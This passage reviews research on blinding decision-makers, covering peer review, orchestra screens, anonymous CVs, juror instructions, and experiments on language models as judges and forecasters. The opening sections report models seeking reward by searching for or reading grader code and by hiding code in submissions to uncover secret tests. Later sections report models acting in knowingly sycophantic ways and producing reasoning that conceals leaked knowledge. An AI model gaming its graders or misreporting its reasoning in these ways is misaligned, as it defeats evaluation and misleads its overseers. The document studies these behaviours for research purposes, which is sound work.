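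The upward trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This may mean that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking. Alternatively, the documents may not have influenced the model as intended, since Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get reliable results and warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

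### What this implies for hiding the grader's wishes

If a model adjusts its behavior to what it thinks the grader wants, an obvious response is to keep it from finding out, much as an employer might conceal a bonus formula. Højmark and colleagues replaced one belief about the grader with another, but did not test a model with no belief about the grader. The closest case is the late checkpoint before it saw any of the invented documents, when it broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Nobody had told it that the grader preferred task completion to honesty, yet it acted much as it did after learning this. This suggests that a model that doesn't know what the grader wants may fall back on whatever its earlier training rewarded.

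Models also try to find out how they are graded. Højmark and colleagues report that both early and late o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or read its code, in up to a third of runs on some sets of tasks. They also cite the evaluation group METR, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests. Restricting access to files would stop some of this, but a model can still guess what the grader rewards, and may guess wrong. Researchers at OpenAI describe how a model can correctly recognise a test of its alignment, yet conclude that the grader rewards following every instruction when the intended behaviour is to refuse a dangerous one. The model may then follow the dangerous instruction, so secrecy about the grader can lead to the behaviour that the developer is trying to prevent.

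More varied training might help the guessing habit spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. If training is split evenly across 100 kinds of task, each with its own grader, a trick that fools one grader earns reward in only 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the current grader rewards can earn reward throughout. *Physics of RL* analyses a simpler model of training and reaches a similar hypothesis, that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is rare at the outset.

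When a developer changes graders often to keep a model from knowing what they want, the model finds it harder to memorise any one grader's preferences, but it is also rewarded for skill at inferring them. The prediction is about varied training, however, and does not account for how well the developer conceals each grader. If the model could find no usable clue to what a grader wanted, trying to infer it would earn no extra reward, so training would not strengthen the habit.

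## Field studies of blinded human judgement

Researchers have studied how blinding affects real decisions by journals, orchestras and employers. The best evidence comes from peer review, where several conferences and journals have chosen at random which reviewers see the author's name. In hiring, some attempts to help disadvantaged applicants by hiding information appear to have harmed them.

### Reviewers who cannot see the author

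In an early trial from 1987 to 1989, the American Economic Review randomly assigned 1,498 papers to referees who either knew the author's name or did not. Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, found that the blind referees were more critical and that fewer of the papers they read were accepted. Authors at universities just below the top rank and authors outside universities fared worse under blinding, while it made little difference to authors at the very best universities or at low-ranked ones. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, reprints acceptance rates from the trial. For the 20 highest-ranked universities, the rates were about 23% with the name visible and 19% with it hidden. For lower-ranked universities, they were about 10% and 8%.

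Each paper in this trial went through only one kind of review, so Blank had to compare different papers. The trial also could not show which referees had judged better. In 2011 the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, gave up double-blind review. It said that anonymity was hard to maintain and that referees were losing useful information, such as signs of a conflict of interest.

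In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided the reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names. They assigned each paper to two reviewers from each group and analysed 500 papers. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. For a paper with a 30% chance of a favourable review without names, a multiplier of 2.10 would raise that chance to about 47%. The average score across all papers was about the same in both groups, so the names mainly affected which papers did well.

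The two groups were not perfectly comparable, because reviewers at this conference bid for the papers they want to read. Those who could see authors' names bid for about 20 papers each, compared with 25 for the others, and favoured papers from top institutions. Some may have chosen a paper because they already admired the author's work. Tomkins and colleagues also had to adjust for each paper's quality, which they measured by the scores of its two blind reviewers, but these scores agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38). If famous authors do write better papers, such a rough measure would miss part of the difference, and the estimated effect of fame would wrongly include that part.

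Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided both problems by using a single paper. Its authors were Vernon Smith, who has a Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named nobody, and the manuscript then named Smith, Inoua or neither. The reviewers sent back 313 reports, with these recommendations:

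| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

The author's name also changed how reviewers rated specific features of the paper, including whether the data supported its conclusions. This is strong evidence that a name can change reviewers' verdicts, but the study tested only one paper and an extreme contrast in fame. It also can't show which reviewers were right, since a Nobel prize is some evidence that a person does good work.

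Reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua were more lenient than those who accepted an anonymous one. When the comparison included this self-selection, Inoua's disadvantage relative to anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

In ordinary reviewing, the effect of reputation may be much smaller. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Its reviews are officially double-blind, but authors may post preprints, which are public drafts bearing their names. The researchers called a paper open if its preprint appeared before reviewing began, and blind if none appeared until after the decisions. They sorted institutions into ten tiers of prestige and averaged the tiers of each paper's authors. Each one-tier rise in that average went with a review score 0.071 points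 higher for open papers and 0.050 points higher for blind ones, on a scale from 0 to 10. From the lowest tier to the highest, the gap between open and blind papers adds up to about 0.19 points. It was concentrated among borderline papers, where a small change can decide acceptance. When the researchers counted only the first author's institution, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

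These authors chose whether to post preprints, and those who did came from more prestigious institutions. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of reputation. But a reviewer may never see a paper's preprint. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) cites data from another machine learning conference, NeurIPS 2019, where only 21% of the papers with preprints had a reviewer who had seen the paper. The effect on reviewers who know the author could therefore be larger than 0.19 points.

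### Whether blind reviewers choose better papers

These studies show that authors' names affect reviews, but not whether reviewers judge better without them. To find out, Uchida ran an experiment at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference, and followed the papers for five years. Each of 657 submissions went to two randomly chosen reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who did not. Reviewers did not bid on submissions, and they read only a short description and a two-page summary of each.

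Hiding the names left students' average score at about 5.7 out of 10 but lowered the average for more senior applicants from 6.3 to 5.9. If the conference had used only the reviews with names, students' acceptance rate would have been 12 percentage points below that of other applicants. With only the blind reviews, that gap would have almost disappeared. Blinding also narrowed the score gap between institutions, though this result is less certain, and had no clear effect on the gap between men and women.

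Five years later, the blind scores predicted the papers' citations just as well as the scores from reviewers who saw the authors' names. Uchida could rule out that blind selection reduced citations by more than about five per accepted paper, when the average submission had 26. Prestige was somewhat informative, since submissions from the top 20 institutions averaged 33 citations and those from lower-ranked ones 20, but reviewers who saw the names still did not choose better papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but if they favour well-known authors, the comparison is biased against blind review.

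In a second experiment at the same conference, Uchida asked reviewers to predict how each paper would fare and how good the talk would be. Reviewers marked students down mainly because they expected students' talks to be less engaging, and partly because they misjudged the quality of students' papers. Neither belief explained the preference for prestigious institutions. Organizers who value engaging talks might want reviewers to consider the speaker, so blinding can also prevent judges from pursuing a legitimate aim.

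*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* reports a similar result from 530 conference submissions. Reviews with and without author names were about equally good at predicting which papers would eventually be published. The two systems agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, partly because individual reviewers disagree so much. Uchida likewise found that switching to blind review would replace 30% of the accepted papers, but attributed about 25 of those 30 percentage points to chance differences between reviewers. A changed verdict is therefore weak evidence that the name mattered unless the researcher knows how often verdicts change when the name stays the same.

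### How often reviewers know anyway

Removing authors' names from a paper blinds reviewers only if they can't work out who wrote it. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three software research conferences to guess who had written the papers. Depending on the conference, 74 to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. Most contained no guess, but when reviewers did guess, they named at least one author correctly 72 to 85% of the time. Reviewers who considered themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often, but no more accurately. Some reviewers who didn't guess may also have had a good idea who wrote the paper, so these figures could understate how often reviewers recognised an author.

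Shah studied this more directly at a 2023 conference on theoretical computer science. Of the 451 reviews analysed, 254 were by reviewers who had no idea who the authors were, 110 by reviewers who knew, and 87 by reviewers who had a reasonable guess. The conference then revealed the names and let reviewers revise what they had written. Only 7.1% of the scores changed, and the changes had almost no relation to the rank of the authors' institutions. Reviewers who already knew the authors changed their scores about as often as those who had no idea. Names may therefore matter less once a reviewer has committed to a judgement, although these reviewers knew that researchers would examine any changes.

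Blinding can help even when it fails for some reviewers. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, a randomised trial at a medical journal, blinding succeeded for 73% of reviewers. Reviews of blinded manuscripts averaged 3.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.1 for unblinded ones. Shah cites another randomised trial that found no difference in quality.

Leaked identities may also help some authors more than others. In 2024 the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose conferences cover language technology, lifted its ban on posting preprints during review. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) found that by 2025, 52% of papers from the 50 institutions that publish most had a preprint available during review, compared with 36% from institutions outside the top 250. For papers from the top 50, reviewers who said they knew the authors gave an average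 score of 3.47 out of 5, compared with 3.21 from those who did not. For other institutions there was no significant difference. But the reviews covered only accepted papers, and reviewers may be more likely to know who wrote a paper when it is a better one.

### Screens at orchestra auditions

Hertwig and colleagues cite orchestra screens as a case where blinding worked. The best-known evidence comes from Goldin and Rouse's *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), which used audition records from eight major American orchestras that had adopted screens at different times. Some musicians had auditioned both with and without a screen, so Goldin and Rouse could compare the same person's results under each condition. They estimated that a screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%, and her chance of winning a final round severalfold.

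These figures are much less certain than their fame suggests. In the simple averages, women did worse relative to men when they played behind a screen than when the jury could see them. Goldin and Rouse argued that screens had encouraged weaker female players to audition, so they relied on musicians who had played under both conditions, which left them with small samples. They acknowledged that some of their estimates were very imprecise and that, in semi-final rounds, women consistently did worse behind a screen. In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen drew attention to the simple averages and the small samples, and the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the data were too noisy to support a strong conclusion.

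Women's share of the top five American orchestras rose from under 5% in 1970 to about 25% in the mid-1990s. But orchestras did not adopt audition screens at random, and more women were training as musicians over the same period. The study is reasonable evidence that screens may have helped, but it is too weak to show by how much.

### Anonymous CVs and bans on asking about criminal records

In 2010 and 2011, the French public employment service randomly assigned participating firms to receive either ordinary CVs or CVs without names and other identifying details. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports that anonymous CVs reduced the share of minority candidates who got an interview from about one in ten to about one in 22, while other candidates' chances improved. The study counted candidates as minority if they came from immigrant families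 or lived in deprived neighbourhoods.

One explanation is that employers could no longer make allowances for an applicant's background. An employer may take a long gap between jobs less seriously if they can see that the applicant grew up in a poor district. An anonymous CV still shows the gap, but not where the applicant grew up. Participation was also voluntary, and the firms that took part tended to be those that already treated minority candidates relatively well. The trial therefore shows that blinding can harm candidates when the employer is sympathetic, but not what would happen if the law required prejudiced employers to use anonymous CVs.

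American "ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, where applicants used to tick a box. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular, because they are more likely to have a record. But an employer who can't ask about an applicant's record may estimate it from the average for the applicant's group.

Suppose, for example, that 100 White and 100 Black men apply for jobs, and that 20 of the White applicants and 40 of the Black applicants have criminal records. An employer who asks about records and rejects everyone who has one will consider 80 White and 60 Black applicants. If the employer can't ask, and rejects anyone whose chance of having a record seems to be above 30%, all 100 White applicants pass and all 100 Black applicants fail, including the 60 who no longer have a way to show that they don't have a record.

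Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, studied laws that bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect, and varied whether the applicant had a conviction and whether his name was typical of Black or White Americans. Among employers that had asked about criminal records, White applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws took effect and 43% more afterward. The experiment measured only callbacks, so it can't show how many people would have been hired.

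*The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) examined employment itself, using a national household survey to compare places that adopted bans at different times. The bans appeared to reduce employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%. This finding is less secure than the callback experiment's, because the places that adopted bans may have differed in other ways. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser) corrected errors in the coding of the laws and found a similar effect in the original survey, but no clear effect in a larger one.

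### What carries over from people to machines

Blind review hides a cue to the author's standing and leaves the work itself for the reviewer to judge. Ban-the-box laws hide an individual's criminal record but leave a name that suggests the person's race, and employers then judge the applicant by a group average. A language model could do much the same if a designer deletes the record but leaves the name, because it has learned many associations between names and circumstances. Removing the name as well would not prevent this if the file still contained proxies for race.

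The effect of blinding also depends on what evidence remains. Cosyne's reviewers could select papers from two-page summaries equally well with or without names, but French employers had only a CV, which can be hard to interpret without knowing the applicant's background. A model likewise can't make allowances for circumstances missing from its input.

The French trial also shows why a designer should measure the direction of a bias before removing its source. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of hiring decisions by advanced language models that found a slight preference for women and non-White candidates. Hiding names from such a model would take away those candidates' advantage. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the preference is unfair or makes up for some other disadvantage in their files.

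Self-selection complicates the WSDM and French results, because the WSDM reviewers bid for papers and the French firms volunteered for the trial. Tests on models can avoid this problem, since a model does not choose which cases it judges.

Recognition may be a bigger problem with models than with people. Most human reviewers couldn't tell who wrote the papers they read, but Howell and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote 6 out of 10 recent papers. Earlier drafts and news coverage had entered its training data, and the researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts to keep it from recognizing the papers.

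The field experiments also don't show whether telling people to ignore a fact could replace hiding it from them. They compared people who saw a fact with people who did not, and included no group that saw the fact and was told to ignore it. Cosyne came closest to testing this, because it told all its reviewers to judge significance, originality, clarity and relevance. Those who saw the names still gave higher scores to senior applicants, but nobody had explicitly told them to ignore who the authors were.

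## Experiments that tell jurors and models to disregard what they know

Jury research includes the group that the field studies lacked, people who learn a fact before a judge tells them to disregard it. In a typical experiment, volunteers act as jurors in the same invented trial. The researchers vary whether the volunteers hear inadmissible evidence, which court rules exclude, and what the judge tells them about it.

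Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies of this instruction, with 8,474 participants in all. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. A passage quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* describes the remaining effect as small but robust. Appeals courts still treat the instruction as a sufficient safeguard, according to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*

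A small average can conceal a large effect from one kind of evidence. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, recruited 1,432 Americans to judge a deliberately ambiguous case about a man on trial for stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. Some of them also heard about an illegal wiretap of a phone call in which he admitted the theft. The results imply roughly these shares of guilty verdicts:

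| What the mock jurors heard | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% |
| Wiretap, and an instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| Wiretap, and an explanation of the right it violated | 83% |
| Wiretap, and a request to make an effort because disregarding is hard | 75% |
| Wiretap, and a bonus for matching jurors who had not heard it | 75% |

The plain instruction removed about a third of the wiretap's effect, and the request to make an effort removed about half. The bonus is a poor test of simulated ignorance because it went to anyone who matched the majority vote of the uninformed jurors, which was guilty. A juror who predicted that vote perfectly would have convicted.

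Engel and colleagues had expected a criminal record to bias jurors too. They tried five versions of this evidence, some given by a co-worker and some by a police officer, but none significantly changed the verdicts. A 1985 experiment by Wissler and Saks, also quoted by Temple Law School, did find that a record made conviction more likely and that the judge's instructions did not appear to correct this. So although a criminal record is the standard example of a prejudicial fact, it may not bias the verdict in a particular case.

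### Why disregarding is hard

Jurors may not want to disregard evidence that they believe. In an experiment by Kassin and Sommers, which Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) describe in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, 24% of mock jurors convicted a man of murder without hearing an incriminating wiretapped call. When they heard the call and the judge admitted it, 79% convicted. When the judge told them to disregard it because it had been recorded without a warrant, 55% convicted. When the judge told them to disregard it because the recording was too unclear to make out, only 24% did. Jurors could set the call aside when they had a reason to doubt it, and the missing warrant didn't give them one.

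Trying not to think of something can also bring it to mind, because people have to remember what they are avoiding to check that they are avoiding it. In an early experiment about a car accident, mock juries awarded $37,000 on average when they learned that the defendant had insurance, and $46,000 when the judge told them to disregard it. Wistrich and colleagues found the wider research inconsistent. Some studies show the same effect, while in others jurors follow the instruction or even overcorrect.

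People who do put a fact out of mind may keep the conclusions they drew from it. In one experiment, students rated a teaching assistant's niceness at 9.3 out of 10 if they had heard nothing bad about her, and 6.6 if someone had told them something negative. When the informant admitted confusing her with somebody else, the rating was still only 8.1. Hindsight has a similar effect. Once people know how something turned out, they give more weight to the earlier signs that pointed to that result and overestimate how predictable it was.

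Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 American judges to see whether legal training helps people disregard inadmissible information. In one scenario, the judges set damages for a teacher who had lost an arm in a road accident. Some had learned his demand during failed settlement talks, and the materials reminded them that it was inadmissible. Judges who knew of a demand for $175,000 awarded $612,000 on average, compared with about $1.4 million for judges who had heard no figure. In a separate comparison, a demand for $10 million raised the average award from $808,000 to $2.2 million.

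The judges also had difficulty disregarding a private conversation between a lawyer and client, and the sexual history of an alleged rape victim. But they did disregard a confession that the police had obtained in violation of the defendant's right to a lawyer. They also ignored what a search had found when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for it. Wistrich and colleagues recommend that a judge who supervises settlement talks should not also decide the case, which amounts to an information barrier.

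The legal scholar Sklansky (2013) thinks critics expect too much of these instructions. People cannot forget on command, but courts usually ask jurors only to disregard a fact. An instruction is useful if it makes jurors rely on that fact less. Sklansky would judge the instructions by whether the remaining errors add appreciably to the other imperfections of a jury trial.

This defence is stronger for courts than for AI systems. A court's alternative is a new trial with a new jury, which is expensive. A designer can usually give the case to a blinded copy of the model at little cost, so an instruction that only partly works is harder to justify. But a blinded copy doesn't help if the model learned the fact in training.

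### Forecasts of events a model already knows about

Researchers can test a model's forecasting by asking it about future events, but they may have to wait years for the answers. Some instead ask about past events and tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this simulated ignorance is a good substitute for true ignorance. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The answers to 201 of them became known before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates when their training data ends), and the answers to the other 276 became known after the latest.

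Li and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score. If a model gives an event probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score is

(p − y)²

A lower score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If the two sets of questions were equally difficult, a model that could set its knowledge aside would score about equally well on both. With no instruction, the models did much better on the older set. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 closed 48% of this gap overall, including 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that widely reported events such as elections are harder for a model to suppress.

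The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the leakage. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and used GPT-4o to check it, about 98% of the answers made no reference to anything after the date. Yet the models scored better on the older questions. In one case, a Gemini model estimated the chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It reasoned from earlier wars to a rough figure of 10 to 20%, but its final answer was 4%. A good forecaster with no hindsight might also have said 4%, so the leakage becomes clear only from scores on many questions.

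Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length were worse at simulating ignorance. When given the date instruction and reasoning step by step, they had an average gap of 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models, although their reasoning looked slightly cleaner. Li and colleagues think this training rewards both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions, so the models learn to justify answers they already know. They did not test that explanation, and these models may simply remember more.

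Early forecasts by Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so the newer set was probably not much harder. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions about the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended to around the end of that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek's advantage on the late-2024 questions did not come from better forecasting.

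Researchers can get true ignorance by waiting for new events, or by using models trained only on older text.

### Earlier scores shown to judge models

A judge model often sees how an earlier version of a piece of work scored. For example, software may have one model write a summary and another score it, and then repeat the process until the summary passes. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judge models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had picked that score at random from below the pass mark. These are the average changes compared with a prompt that included none of this:

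| Judge model | Change in score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4 |

The changes for Llama 3.1 8B could be due to chance. Nobody told the models that the earlier score was random, so they had some reason to take it seriously. A better test is to tell the model to ignore the score and see whether that removes its effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on a single summary. The added information lowered the model's mark by 0.43 points without a warning and by 0.46 points with one. When the prompt instead asked the model to analyse each criterion step by step, the mark fell by 0.63 points.

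Without the warning, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new mark by about 0.27 points. The warning removed this effect, but the model still marked the summary lower than when it saw no earlier score, perhaps because it still took into account that an earlier attempt had failed.

The same warning worked better on human-labelled data from a company that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. On 219 messages, attaching a wrong label as an earlier verdict cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% with or without the wrong label. Even with the warning, the model switched to the wrong label on seven of the 163 messages it judged correctly without the label. On another 222 messages, which an earlier classifier had got wrong, showing GPT-4.1 the classifier's answer cut the share it corrected from 22% to 11%. With the warning, the share fell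 from 30% to 23%.

### A sympathetic defendant

There is also evidence that a model can set an irrelevant fact aside when people do not. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The legal question was whether someone is guilty of aiding a crime only if the help was specifically directed at that crime. Some versions of the case included a precedent for upholding the conviction, and others a precedent for overturning it. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the court.

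The defendant's attitude was legally irrelevant, but the judges were more likely to rule for him when he was sympathetic. GPT-4o followed the precedent and disregarded sympathy, much as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried many other models and got largely the same result.

The human sample is small, with 31 judges spread over four versions of the case. Whether GPT-4o judged better is also debatable. Posner and Saran note that judges sometimes depart from precedent because they think it leads to a wrong result, and that few people would consider the students qualified to be judges. But the result is encouraging for a designer who wants a model to apply a stated rule regardless of sympathy.

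### Useful reports that models discard

A model that tries to ignore one fact may also discard useful information. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, using a game with a known correct answer. One urn contains mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model must work out which urn a chip came from. A reporter draws another chip from the same urn and announces its colour, and the model must also decide how reliable the reporter is.

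Suppose that 80% of the chips in the red urn are red, 80% of those in the blue urn are blue, and the two urns are equally likely. If a reporter who is truthful 80% of the time announces a red chip, the probability of the red urn should rise from 50% to 68%. A model that puts the reporter's reliability at 50% in effect discards the report, and the probability stays at 50%.

Arnold and colleagues ran 6,600 sessions in English with ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, varying only the description of the reporter. In the configuration with the widest gap, the model discarded the report in 46% of sessions when the reporter was Black and in 9% when the reporter was white. It often presented discarding the report as impartial. When the models did assess a reporter, they gave Black reporters slightly more trust.

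An audit that counts only the assessed reports would miss the problem. If a model discards a share π of reports and rates the rest at an average reliability d, the overall reliability it gives a group is

(1 − π)d + π/2

If d were 0.70 for both groups, such an audit would find no difference. But the overall figures would be 0.61 for the group whose reports the model discards 46% of the time and 0.68 for the group whose reports it discards 9% of the time.

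Instructions made matters worse. A warning that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the rate at which models discarded them. Telling the models to treat the descriptions as irrelevant led them to discard most reports, including those from reporters with no description. Feedback worked better. Arnold and colleagues ran a twelve-round version in which the models learned after each round whether the report was true and received a score for how well they had placed their trust. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white reporters with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations.

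### When an instruction is enough

Instructions to disregard a fact seem most likely to work when the fact doesn't help to answer the question, or when the decision-maker has reason to doubt it. Mock jurors could set aside a recording that nobody could make out. A recorded confession or a remembered election result is harder to disregard, because it is probably true and directly suggests an answer. But sympathy influenced the federal judges even though it was irrelevant, and the judges in the study by Wistrich and colleagues disregarded a confession, perhaps because a constitutional right was at stake.

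Models may also be better at disregarding information when the rest of the material settles the answer. GPT-4o had a precedent to apply in the war crimes case, whereas a model that scores a story has only general criteria. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, the earlier score lowered marks for code reviews by only about 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 for creative writing. But marks for factual answers, which a judge model might also be able to check, fell by 0.34 points, more than for any other kind of text.

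Neither explanation predicts the results reliably, so a designer who wants to use an instruction to disregard a fact has to test it on the intended task. When the fact is in the context, the natural comparison is with the model's answers on a copy that omits the fact. The test should measure changes in individual answers as well as average accuracy, because GPT-4.1 still switched to some wrong labels after the warning had restored its overall accuracy. It should also count the cases the model declines to judge, because the reports from Black reporters were lost that way.

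Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may follow such instructions better. More reasoning has not reliably helped so far. The reasoning models in the forecasting study leaked more than the others, step-by-step analysis made GPT-4.1 more sensitive to the earlier score, and instructions also failed in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation*. In the experiment by Arnold and colleagues, the racial bias in discarding reports grew as the models' reasoning effort increased.

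## Experiments that remove information from a model's context

A designer can find out what a model would decide without a certain fact by deleting the fact from its context and running the model again. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, by Brian Christian and Matan Mazor, used these blinded answers to measure how well models simulate ignorance. The paper tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in September 2024.

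### How far instructions move a model from its blinded answer

Christian and Mazor used 65 scenarios in which someone must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. "Yes" always favoured the person. Each scenario came in eight versions, describing a man or a woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. A ninth version left out race and gender and used the pronoun "they".

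A model gives each possible answer a probability. If p is the probability of "yes" and "no" is the only alternative, the strength of the answer is

ln( p / (1 − p) )

The unit is the logit. A score of 0 means that the two answers are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. For each of the 520 prompts that mentioned race and gender, Christian and Mazor measured how far the score lay from the blinded score, in either direction. These are the average distances:

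| Instruction to the model | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Say what you would have decided if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a redacted version in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

A distance of 3.85 logits changes the odds by a factor of about 47, and 9.24 logits by a factor of about 10,000. Asking GPT-4.1 to answer as if it did not know the person's race and gender therefore moved its answer much further from the one it gave when that information was not in its context.

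The instructions did partly reduce the average differences between groups. But suppose a model scores 0 when blinded to gender, +1 for men and −1 for women. An instruction that moves both groups to +5 removes the gap between them, but raises the average distance from the blinded answer from 1 to 5. Asking the models what they would have decided without the information had some of this effect, pushing them towards "yes", particularly where the blinded answer leaned towards "no".

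Instructions could also reverse a bias. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants of every race by an average of 0.67 logits. When instructed to answer as if it did not know their gender, it disfavoured them by 1.95 logits.

These distances don't measure how many decisions changed. A model that goes from 99.3% to 99.9999% certain of "yes" has moved about 9 logits but still gives the same answer. Some of the increase may come from the extra wording, since any added sentence can shift a model's odds.

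The last row of the table shows the result of blinding a model within the conversation. After the model had seen the full scenario, the researchers supplied a redacted version as though the model had written it, and asked it to consider only that text. Race and gender no longer had a significant effect on average, but the model's answers were still far from those it gave when it saw only a redacted version. Redaction therefore needs to happen before the model reads the case, or in a separate run.

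### Consulting a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor then gave both models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves and reading its answer. The models had to decide when to use the tool and write the redacted prompt themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing either, GPT-4.1 used it 35% of the time and Qwen 8%. Both models almost never used it when told not to discriminate.

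The redactions were often poor. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but under these two instructions it left gendered pronouns in 33% and 18% of its calls. Qwen did so in 78% and 65% of its calls, and sometimes stated the race or gender as well. Some calls left out the question itself, as if the copy had access to the earlier conversation.

To test whether the models would follow a properly blinded copy, the researchers themselves redacted the scenarios and gave each model its copy's answer. Both models usually followed that answer. Their answers came closer to the blinded ones than with any other method, and no significant racial or gender bias remained.

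Another experiment used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over washing up. The prompt always contained both people's accounts, but the researchers varied which person was the user and whose account came first. Attributing a position to the user raised GPT-4.1's support for it by 9.3 logits on average, and Qwen's by 16.1. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person instead, by 5.9 logits.

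For the blinded copy, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 overrode the copy's answer in 24% of cases where it went against the user and 17% of cases where it favoured the user. Qwen also overrode the copy less often when its answer favoured the user. Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But because GPT-4.1 also overrode many answers that favoured the user, only the 7-point difference is evidence of favouritism.

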